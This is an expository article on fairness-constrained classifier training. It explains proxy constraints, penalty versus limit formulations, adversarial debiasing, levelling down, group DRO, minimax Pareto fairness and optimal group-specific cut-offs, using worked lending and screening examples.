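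With two groups, the covariance equals $\bar z(1-\bar z)$ times the difference between the groups' average distances. The constraint therefore equalises average distances, but the acceptance rate is the share of people whose distance is above zero. Suppose 60% of group A have a distance of $+1$ and 40% have $-1$, while 20% of group B have $+5$ and 80% have $-1$. Both averages are 0.2, so the covariance is zero, but the lender accepts 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their measure and the real rule is only empirical. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found that many stand-ins have this defect, and that a model that satisfies one can be "surprisingly unfair".

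A better stand-in flattens out, so that a very high score counts little more than a moderately high one. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) replaces each approval with $\tanh(c\max(0,f(x)))$, where $c$ is now a constant that sets the steepness. In the example above, $c=1$ gives a gap of 26 points and $c=3$ gives almost exactly the true 40. But a steeper curve is also flatter away from the boundary, so the zero-gradient problem returns for most applicants. Such curves also make the problem nonconvex, which matters less for neural networks because their training is nonconvex anyway. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) builds its constraints from such curves despite the nonconvexity.

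Even an accurate proxy does not determine who is made worse off when the gap closes. In the bank data, where the model predicted who would sign up for a deposit, Zafar and colleagues' constraint closed the gap between age groups only by moving younger and older clients out of the "likely to subscribe" class. They also tried a version that minimises the covariance while still accepting everyone in the advantaged group whom the unconstrained model had accepted. This version raised acceptance in both groups but was less accurate than the first constraint at the same level of parity.

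### Setting a price or setting a limit

Even with a smooth measure of unfairness, the designer must choose between penalizing unfairness with a fixed weight and setting a limit on it. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer limits because a limit means the same thing when others are added. For example, a requirement to find 80% of the positive cases in India stays the same when ten more countries get their own requirements, but adding ten more penalties can change what the first penalty achieves.

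There may also be models that no fixed weight can select. In the previous section's example, one model had 100 mistakes and a 20-point gap, and another had 140 mistakes and no gap. Suppose a third has 135 mistakes and a 5-point gap. A designer who wants a single model with a gap of at most 5 points should choose the third, but no weight gives it the lowest total of mistakes plus penalty. If each point of gap counts as less than two mistakes, the first model has the lowest total, and if it counts as more, the second does.

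In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) show how sensitive the result is to the penalty's weight. They trained networks to predict whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000, and penalised differences in average loss between five marital-status groups. The last column gives the largest violation of a limit of 0.05 on validation data.

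| Penalty weight | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |

The useful range of penalty weights is narrow, and finding it took several training runs. In a second task, on race in Oklahoma with a different penalty, raising the weight from 2 to 3 increased the loss from 0.421 to 0.539. At a weight of 4 the loss was 0.676, barely better than the 0.693 a coin flip would score. In Virginia, all four settings tried for one constrained algorithm gave losses between 0.530 and 0.542 with almost no violation. The well-tuned penalty still had a slightly lower loss, so the main advantages of constraints are that they need less tuning and make the designer's intent explicit.

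If a constraint caps each group's false positive rate at 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen it by raising the overall rate. An overall rate of 8% lets a group's rate be 2 percentage points higher, while an overall rate of 16% allows 4. Cotter and colleagues therefore recommend setting the slack in percentage points rather than as a ratio.

### Showing the real constraint to the auditor

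In the game between learner and auditor, only the learner needs gradients of the constraint, since the auditor just measures how large each violation is. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, therefore give the two players different versions. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be the real violation of constraint $i$, computed from counts of people, and let $\tilde g_i(\theta)\ge g_i(\theta)$ be a smooth upper bound, the "proxy". The learner minimises the first of these functions and the auditor maximises the second:

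$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\lambda_0\,\text{loss}(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta).$$

The weights $\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\dots$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The auditor shifts weight from the loss to the constraints when they are violated, and shifts it back when they hold. Suppose the lender allows a 5-point gap, the real gap is 4 points and the smooth version puts it at 7. If both players used the smooth version, the auditor would keep raising the constraint's weight and accuracy would suffer needlessly. With the real count, the auditor lets that weight fall.

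The game is no longer zero-sum, which makes a standard equilibrium hard to compute. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough if the auditor uses a more elaborate update rule. The result is again a lottery over models, and they show that for $m$ constraints it can be reduced to at most $m+1$ models. The lottery nearly satisfies the real constraints on average, but the guarantee on its loss is weaker because it compares the lottery only with models that satisfy the stricter smooth constraints. The proof also assumes either convex functions or a perfect optimiser, and neither assumption holds when training neural networks.

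They tested the method with linear models on US income data. In each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people), the model had to correctly identify people who earned over $50,000 at no less than 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results for the two groups that fell short without a constraint.

| Training method | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
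| Smooth version for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Real version for the auditor | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the smooth version for both players overshot the target and added 1.3 points of error. The proxy method did not measurably reduce accuracy. It met the 95% target exactly in training but missed it slightly on new people.

Their larger comparison, on seven data sets, gave more mixed results. On the same income data, with a somewhat different set-up, the version with the theoretical guarantee had a test violation of 5.6 points, the same as the unconstrained model, while a simpler update rule without a guarantee reduced it to 0.6. On the bank marketing data, one run with the smooth version for both players produced a model that predicted "no" for every client, which satisfies demographic parity perfectly but is useless to the bank.

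### A second network that guesses the group

Adversarial debiasing uses a second network in place of a formula for the gap between groups. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor alongside an adversary, a network trained to predict the protected attribute from the predictor's output. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the score is useful only if it contains information about the group that the outcome doesn't. The fairness condition holds if the score doesn't improve even the best possible adversary's predictions.

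Let $W$ be the predictor's weights, $L_P$ its loss and $L_A$ the adversary's loss. The adversary trains in the ordinary way, while the predictor takes a step against the direction

$$\nabla_W L_P-\text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\,\nabla_W L_A.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient of the predictor's loss. The second removes the part of that gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task can't help the adversary. The third raises the adversary's loss, with strength $\alpha$. For example, suppose $\nabla_W L_P=(3,1)$ and $\nabla_W L_A=(1,0)$. The projection removes $(3,0)$, and the third term then gives $(-\alpha,1)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against this direction changes the predictor's loss by about $\eta(3\alpha-1)$, so prediction improves if $\alpha$ is below 1/3 and gets worse if it is above.

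In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave the predictor a protected attribute $r$ and a feature $u$ correlated with it. Ordinary training gave both a weight of 0.7. Training with the adversary gave $u$ a weight of 0.6 and $r$ a weight of $-0.6$, so the model used $r$ to subtract the group difference contained in $u$, which would have remained if $r$ had been deleted.

On US income data, the method nearly achieved equalized odds between the sexes, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The model had missed 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men, and afterwards it missed 45% and 43%. If these had been loan approvals, creditworthy women would have gained almost nothing, since the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women than before (327 instead of 325). It also identified 222 fewer high-earning men and wrongly labelled 313 women as high earners, up from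 120.

Training two networks against each other is unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that badly chosen settings made training diverge quickly, and that the model often drifted towards demographic parity when they were aiming for equalized odds. They got training to work by raising $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the steps, while shrinking the step size in proportion to $1/t$. The designer also can't state a slack, because $\alpha$ is a penalty weight, with the drawbacks of any fixed penalty.

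A more basic problem is that the predictor learns to fool one particular adversary. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, note that a new attacker can generally still detect the protected attribute in language models after such training. They used several adversaries and trained them to rely on different features, which reduced bias further and made training more stable. Anyone who uses the method should test the finished model with a new attacker, because the training adversary's failure is only weak evidence that the protected attribute can't be detected.

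### The constrained algorithms on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues compared four algorithms that handle constraints directly and update a network from mini-batches. They describe their benchmark as the first of its kind. No existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for networks of this type, so the comparison is purely empirical.

The plain augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic term to the usual priced violations. With loss $F$, constraint values $C$ and multipliers $y$, it works on

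$$F(\theta)+y^\top C(\theta)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert C(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The smoothed version, SSL-ALM, adds a term that keeps the weights close to a slowly moving average of their past values. The switching subgradient method needs no multipliers. It takes a step to reduce the loss if the violation measured on a mini-batch is within tolerance, and a step to reduce the violation otherwise. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss and respects an approximation of the constraints. It combines batches of random size to cancel sampling bias. Its results varied a lot between runs.

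The first task used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with race reduced to white and non-white, and limited the difference between the two groups' average losses to 0.005. The table's two fairness columns show how far the groups' rates are from their mean on test data, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Error | Acceptance rates (points) | Equalized odds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20.9% | 9.8 | 15.5 |
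| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 5.8 | 11.4 |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The results favor SSL-ALM, because the plain augmented Lagrangian method made the groups' predictive values differ much more on test data than the unconstrained model did. But SSL-ALM reduced the equalized-odds deviation by less than a third and raised error by 1.4 points.

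The switching method satisfied its constraint better than any other method in training, but its acceptance rates differed slightly more between groups than with no constraint. This is probably because the benchmark limits differences in loss, which is a proxy for differences in acceptance rates. The switching method gave most people scores near the middle of the range, so everyone's loss was similar and the constraint held, but small differences in score around the cut-off still decided who was accepted.

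In the Oklahoma task, the augmented Lagrangian methods satisfied the limit in training, but their loss differences shifted slightly to one side on unseen people. In the Virginia task, the unconstrained network exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. The network trained with a fixed penalty met all five limits in training but eventually exceeded the one for divorced people on test data. Kliachkin and colleagues report no such failure for the three constrained algorithms they ran on this task. The Virginia limit was 0.05, ten times the Oklahoma limit, which probably helped.

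### Why constraints fail on new people

A constraint that holds in training can fail on new data simply because the training sample misstates the true rates. If the lender approves about 80% of the people who would repay, the standard error of the gap between 360 such people in group A and 160 in group B is 3.8 points. An optimiser that stops as soon as the measured gap reaches the 5-point limit could easily leave a true gap of 10. In Cotter and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS data, a small network met its equal-opportunity constraints almost exactly on 4,320 training examples. The largest violation was then 8.5 points on 612 validation examples and 1.1 points on 1,225 test examples. A lender or court with only one of those samples could come to quite different conclusions about the same model. (Without constraints, the figures were 21.4 and 10.8 points, so training with them did help.)

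More data is the direct remedy, and for demographic parity it can be easy to get. The lender can measure that constraint on every applicant, including those it refused, because it doesn't use outcomes. Measuring equalized odds requires outcomes, which the lender doesn't observe for applicants it refused.

A further problem is that large networks can fit every training example. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so the constraint has nothing left to correct in training. The mistakes appear only on new people, mostly those in groups with few training examples. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. Between training and test data, the equalized-odds gap grew more than ten times as much as the error rate.

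FIFA changes the loss so that the network has to classify small groups with more room to spare. An example's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Deng and colleagues derive a bound in which each subgroup, meaning people with the same label $y$ and protected attribute $a$, contributes a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{y,a}\sqrt{n_{y,a}}},$$

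where $n_{y,a}$ is the subgroup's size and $\gamma_{y,a}$ its smallest margin. A small subgroup therefore needs a larger margin. During training, FIFA subtracts a handicap from the score of the correct class:

$$\Delta_{y,a}=\frac{C}{\tilde n_y^{1/4}}+\delta_{y,a}.$$

Here $\tilde n_y$ is the size of the class, adjusted for how unevenly its subgroups are represented, and $C$ is a tunable constant. Dividing the adjusted size by 16 doubles the first term. The extra handicap $\delta_{y,a}$ is zero for the largest subgroup in each class, and the designer tunes it for the others. The handicap applies only during training, so the finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

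Deng and colleagues combined this loss with the grid search from the previous section. With a tolerance of 1 point, ordinary training violated equalized odds by 6.7% on training data and 20.3% on test data. With FIFA, the violations were 5.3% and 2.8%. A simpler loss that sets margins by class size alone reduced the test violation to 5.4%, so most of the improvement came from handling rare classes and the rest from handling groups.

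These figures somewhat overstate FIFA's performance, because Deng and colleagues reported the settings that did best on the test data, and FIFA has the most settings to tune. Its advantage persisted when they repeated the training 20 times with those settings. For logistic regression, the benefit depended on the data. The fairness violation on test data fell from 6.7% to 2.8% for US incomes, but only from 4.43% to 4.35% for Dutch occupations, where ordinary training already generalized well to new people.

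## Minimising the worst-off group's error instead of equalising

A limit on the gap between two groups doesn't specify how the gap should close. For example, in the adversarial debiasing experiment on US incomes, the gap shrank almost entirely because the model correctly identified fewer high-earning men. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for making a better-served group worse off without benefiting anyone else.

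Their main example is cancer screening. Suppose a hospital's model finds 900 of 1,000 cancers in group A and 800 of 1,000 in group B, and the hospital wants equal detection rates with as few extra mistakes as possible, counting both missed cancers and false alarms. Reclassifying the patients whose predictions are least certain adds the fewest mistakes, so the hospital starts with them. Say the first percentage point of change in either group adds one mistake, the second adds two, and so on. Raising group B to 90% then adds 55 mistakes, while moving both groups to 85% adds only 30, so 85% is the best choice under the equality constraint. The constraint rules out raising group B to 85% and leaving group A at 90%, which would add only 15 mistakes, find 50 more cancers in group A and be just as good for group B.

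Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the introductory example of the Fairlearn toolkit, which applies the exponentiated gradient method to US income data. They tried three constraints, and each raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. Researchers usually publish only the gap between the groups, so readers can't see that the better-off group's rate fell.

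The levelling-down objection comes from moral philosophy, where it is made against strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself even when it benefits nobody. A well-known legal case shows why people find this view hard to accept. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, was ordered to desegregate its swimming pools and closed them all instead, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. Egalitarians often reply that they value welfare as well as equality, so they can agree that levelling down makes things worse overall. This reply can't defend a constraint that measures only the gap between groups' errors, because such a constraint ignores how large the errors are.

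Levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. For example, to support same-sex couples, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such cases but point out that developers who enforce fairness constraints rarely have such an aim.

### Image models that got worse for everyone

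In computer vision, a fairness constraint can also harm the group it was meant to help. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) tested oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and several other methods on celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. Averaged over 13 labels, every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, even though equal opportunity is defined by that rate.

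Their explanation splits each group's error into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (systematic error, for example because the model is too simple) and variance $V$ (error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training data). The gap between the groups is

$$\big|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\big|.$$

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, which leaves a gap of roughly $|V_A-V_B|$ that a penalty computed on the same data can't detect. The penalty can still shrink the gap on new photographs by making the network worse overall, since a network that guesses at random has equal error rates for both groups.

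Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic faces for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on held-out data. With four groups, defined by sex and the true label, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller experiment with only the two sexes as groups, worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the equal-opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have rejected the improvement.

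All of this evidence comes from one collection of photographs and one protected attribute, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is elsewhere. The explanation also applies only to fairness measures that a perfect predictor satisfies, so it doesn't cover demographic parity.

### Training on the group with the largest loss

The main alternative drops the gap and minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$, the objective is

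$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the maximum over $q$ puts all the weight on the worst-off group. Making a better-off group worse never lowers this objective, so an optimiser has nothing to gain from levelling down.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm for this objective, known as group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps:

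1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale the group weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network, scaled by the weight of the example's group.

With $\eta_q=1$ and losses of 0.3 in group A and 0.6 in group B, one draw from each group moves the weights from 0.50 each to 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B. If the losses stayed the same, ten draws from each would move them to 0.05 and 0.95. The auditor in constrained training uses nearly the same update, but its weights depend on violations of a limit instead of on the losses. Here the designer has no slack to choose. Some developers use similar worst-group weights when fine-tuning language models on people's preferences.

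Group DRO fails on large networks because there is no worst-off group to prioritise once every training loss is near zero, as Zietlow and colleagues later explained. Sagawa and colleagues showed this failure by training networks to recognise blond hair in the same celebrity photographs. The smallest of their four groups, blond men, had 1,387 of about 163,000 training images. Strong regularisation, here a penalty on large network weights set to 1,000 times the usual strength, keeps the network from memorising its training data.

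| Training | Regularisation | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Standard | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | Strong | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Neither change helps alone, but together they more than double worst-group accuracy and lower average accuracy by about one point. Stopping training early works about as well.

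Small groups still overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. In a bird-recognition task whose smallest group had 56 training images, the added term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Fixed weights are simpler but less reliable. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, sampling all groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

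*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) extends the method to private training, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. Its algorithm adjusts how often it samples each group and how far each example can move the model. It achieved higher worst-group accuracy than other private methods without lowering overall accuracy.

### When nobody recorded the groups

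Many services don't know their users' race or dialect. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, protect every group above a chosen size without knowing who belongs to it. The designer picks the smallest share of the population to protect, $\alpha_{\min}$, and then minimises

$$C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)^2\big]}+\eta$$

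over both the model $\theta$ and the cut-off $\eta$. Here $\ell(\theta;Z)$ is the loss on a random person's data, and the constant $C$ grows as $\alpha_{\min}$ shrinks. People whose loss is below the cut-off drop out of the calculation, and the square gives large losses extra influence. With a cut-off of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, 0.7 counts as 0.04 and 1.1 counts as 0.36. In practice the software trains a model at one cut-off, then tries others and keeps the best.

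The minimised quantity is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least $\alpha_{\min}$ of the population. The bound is tight when people within a group have similar losses, but it can be very loose if the largest losses are spread across groups.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They had 1,000 crowd workers copy out tweets using different versions of it, then used their answers to simulate how users would respond over time. The median satisfaction of the minority-dialect group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction in the majority group fell slightly.

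They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination. Those people may simply have wrong labels, and a few corrupted records can look just like a neglected minority.

### Noisy groups and remaining gaps

Known groups can also have noisy labels. Suppose a quarter of group B's labels are wrong at random, so no model can get its measured error much below 25%, while a good model could reach 5% in group A. The min-max objective depends only on the highest group error, which here is group B's, so a model with 5% error in group A scores no better than one with 25%.

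*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) considers only models on the Pareto frontier between groups, where no group's loss can fall unless another's rises, and chooses the one with the smallest worst-group loss. This rules out models that needlessly raise the loss of better-off groups. The algorithm trains a model on a weighted sum of group losses, shifts weight towards the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far, and retrains.

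They also prove that no model with equal losses across groups is better for any group than the minimax Pareto model. If every group has the same loss, that loss is also the worst-group loss, so it can't be below the smallest achievable worst-group loss. No group's loss in the minimax Pareto model exceeds that minimum.

Martinez and colleagues tested the method on predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. The last row includes a post-training correction meant to equalise accuracy.

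| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |

The correction lowered average accuracy by almost 4 points without helping the worst-off group, a clear case of levelling down. But a 17-point gap is still large, and minimax training had already lowered average accuracy by 13 points. On US income data, minimax training hardly changed the accuracy gap between women and men (10.8 points, against 11.9 with ordinary training). In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), however, minimax training scored better than uniform sampling on six unfairness measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds.

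The Pareto condition doesn't fully solve the noise problem either. If raising group A's error from 5% to 20% would lower group B's from 25.2% to 25.1%, the minimax rule accepts the trade. It accepts any loss to another group in exchange for even a tiny gain for the worst-off group, as long as the other group doesn't become the worst off.

### Rules that forbid harm

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, compare each group's progress with what is possible for that group. Let $b_g$ be the loss in group $g$ of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average, and $m_g$ the loss of the best model for that group alone. They maximise the smallest value of

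$$\rho_g(\theta)=\frac{b_g-L_g(\theta)}{b_g-m_g}.$$

A group with noisy labels has little possible improvement, and therefore a small denominator, so it no longer dominates the objective just because its loss is high. In an example that predicts income from age in North Dakota, minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best model gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but gave white workers −74%, which is worse than the baseline. The new objective gave both groups 57%. It also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, but this guarantee is weak if the baseline is a crude average and a much better model is already in use.

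Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a floor, such as a detection rate of at least 85% for every group. Nobody benefits if a group already above the floor falls towards it. On US income data, a floor on the rate of favourable decisions raised women's rate to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, and the results come from training data only. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate floor for each group, which also prevents levelling down. The choice of rate matters, however, because a model that flags every patient meets any floor on detection.

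### When the number of places is fixed

Defenders of equality constraints can reply that the objection assumes one group's loss is avoidable. If a school has 100 places, a place that one group loses goes to someone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that scarcity can justify taking from an advantaged group, but note that classifiers typically aren't limited to a fixed number of positive decisions.

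Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that equal opportunity and maximising the worst-off group's successes lead to the same allocation if base rates are equal, every group could use more places, and the allocation rule is flexible enough.

Equal opportunity can greatly reduce the total number of successes when a model is much less accurate for one group. Suppose 80% of the students a school's model picks from group A succeed, but only 20% of those it picks from group B, because it has poorer records on them. Both groups are equally large and equally talented. Giving all 100 places to group A produces 80 successes. Equal opportunity requires the same number of successes from each group, so it gives 20 places to group A and 80 to group B, which produces 32 successes in total. If only 1% of the students picked from group B succeeded, the total under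 equal opportunity would be about 2.

Bachmat and Livni Navon therefore suggest proportional fairness, which for two equal groups maximises the product of their successes. Under this rule, the school would split the places evenly and get 50 successes. With two groups of equal size and a well-calibrated model, the rule always achieves at least half as many successes as the unconstrained allocation.

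Whether the levelling-down objection applies therefore depends more on whether resources are limited than on the field. A speech recogniser can improve for one accent without getting worse for another. The same is true of cancer screening if the hospital can scan everyone the model flags. If it can do only 100 scans a week, screening is more like school admissions, where a place given to one applicant is unavailable to another.

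## Why a constraint costs accuracy, and when it does not

A lender that knew every applicant's true probability of repaying could calculate exactly how much accuracy a constraint costs. No lender knows this, but the calculation shows where the loss comes from and when it should be small. (A system that has to explore can also lose learning speed, which is a separate cost.)

### A separate cut-off for each group

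Let $\eta$ be the probability that an applicant repays, given their file and their group. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the most accurate rule approves everyone with $\eta>1/2$.

Suppose demographic parity fixes the share of each group that the lender must approve. If the lender approves someone in group B with $\eta=0.4$ and refuses someone else in group B with $\eta=0.7$, swapping the two decisions keeps the group's acceptance rate the same and raises the expected number of correct decisions about these two people from 0.7 to 1.3. The lender can keep swapping until everyone it approves in the group has a higher $\eta$ than everyone it refuses, so the group has a single cut-off. The same argument gives group A a cut-off, but the two cut-offs need not be equal.

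Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for courts that detain defendants above a risk threshold. They also proved it for equal false positive rates, where a one-for-one swap doesn't work because it changes the rate. Suppose a court detains some low-risk defendants and releases some high-risk defendants from the same group. If it reverses equal numbers of these decisions, it detains fewer harmless people, so it can detain more high-risk defendants until the false positive rate returns to its original level. The court then detains more people in total but the same number of harmless ones, so it prevents more violent crime. Because each group's rate is unchanged, the result also holds for constraints with slack.

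The cut-offs have an explicit formula, which Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive for any amount of slack. For demographic parity, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of all applicants and group A has the higher acceptance rate, the cut-offs are

$$\tau_A=\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_A},\qquad \tau_B=\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_B}.$$

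The number $t$ is zero if the unconstrained gap is already within the slack. Otherwise it is the smallest value that brings the gap down to the slack. With $t=0.04$ the formula gives 0.533 and 0.45, the same cut-offs that the learner reached in its game against the auditor. For equal opportunity the correction multiplies the cut-off instead of adding to it:

$$\tau_A=\frac{p_{A1}}{2p_{A1}-t},\qquad \tau_B=\frac{p_{B1}}{2p_{B1}+t},$$

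where $p_{A1}$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group A and would repay (0.36 in the example), and $p_{B1}$ is the same for group B (0.16). At $t=0.04$ the cut-offs are 0.529 and 0.444.

When the learner in that game couldn't use the protected attribute, it adjusted each applicant's cut-off according to how well their file fitted each group. Menon and Williamson (2017) prove in *The cost of fairness in classification* that this is the best rule under demographic parity. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends such corrections to several protected attributes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend them to decisions with more than two outcomes in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. Their classifier applies a bonus or a penalty to each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total.

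The optimal rule is the same whichever technique produces the model. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that if a rule may treat groups differently, every rule on the Pareto frontier uses group-specific cut-offs, for a wide range of fairness measures. Their theorem covers one measure at a time, so it leaves out equalized odds. They also found that a model produced by a training-time method from US income data had learned blurred versions of these cut-offs without access to the protected attribute. This is a problem for anyone who considers different cut-offs discriminatory but constrained training acceptable.

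The optimal cut-off can even be reversed, so that the rule selects people below it instead of above it. Wilms and Heitz consider a designer who wants two groups to get the same average benefit from a treatment that saves sick patients and harms healthy ones. In their synthetic example, most of the frontier consists of rules that withhold the treatment from the patients in one group who are most likely to be ill. These rules are an extreme form of levelling down, and they are optimal because they lower the group's average benefit with the smallest loss to the decision maker.

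### What each changed decision costs

Only people between the old and new cut-offs get a different decision, so they account for the whole loss. Menon and Williamson's formula, rescaled to count mistakes, is

$$\text{added error rate}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|2\eta-1|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the decision changes}\}\Big].$$

Changing the decision about someone with $\eta=0.5$ adds no expected mistakes, because either decision is equally likely to be wrong. Changing the more accurate decision adds 0.05 expected mistakes at $\eta=0.475$ and a full mistake at 0 or 1. When the lender moved its cut-offs to 0.533 for group A and 0.45 for group B, it changed 30 decisions in group A, adding an average of 0.033 mistakes each, and 40 in group B, adding an average of 0.05 each. The total is the three extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

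Zeng and colleagues prove that each further cut in the gap lowers accuracy at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. If scores near the cut-offs are evenly spread, closing the lender's 20-point gap completely adds about 5.3 mistakes. The first 5 points account for only 0.3 of these and the last 5 for 2.3, so leaving a 5-point gap avoids over 40% of the added mistakes.

A perfect predictor has no borderline cases, so every decision the constraint changes is certain to be wrong. The table shows what the lender from the first section would lose.

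| Rule | Approved, A / B | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 360 / 160 | 0 | 100% |
| Demographic parity at 60% | 360 / 240 | 80 | 92% |
| Demographic parity at 50% | 300 / 200 | 100 | 90% |
| Demographic parity at 40% | 240 / 160 | 120 | 88% |
| Demographic parity, 5-point slack | 360 / 220 | 60 | 94% |
| Equalized odds | 360 / 160 | 0 | 100% |

Closing the gap by one point means changing four decisions in group B or six in group A, because group B is smaller. The most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity is therefore to accept 60% of both groups, which wrongly approves 80 people in group B and lowers accuracy by 8 points. Allowing a 5-point gap reduces the loss to 6 points. All 240 would-be defaulters in group B have a repayment probability of zero, so no cut-off can pick out the 80, and the lender has to choose them by lottery or some other arbitrary rule.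 Equalized odds does not lower accuracy, because the perfect predictor already satisfies it.

A better model thus makes equalized odds cheaper but can make demographic parity more expensive.

Who gets the wrong decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a default costs six times as much as turning away someone who would repay, the 60% rule costs the equivalent of 480 lost customers and the 40% rule only 120. A profit-seeking lender would then accept 40% of both groups, refusing 120 creditworthy people in group A and helping nobody in group B.

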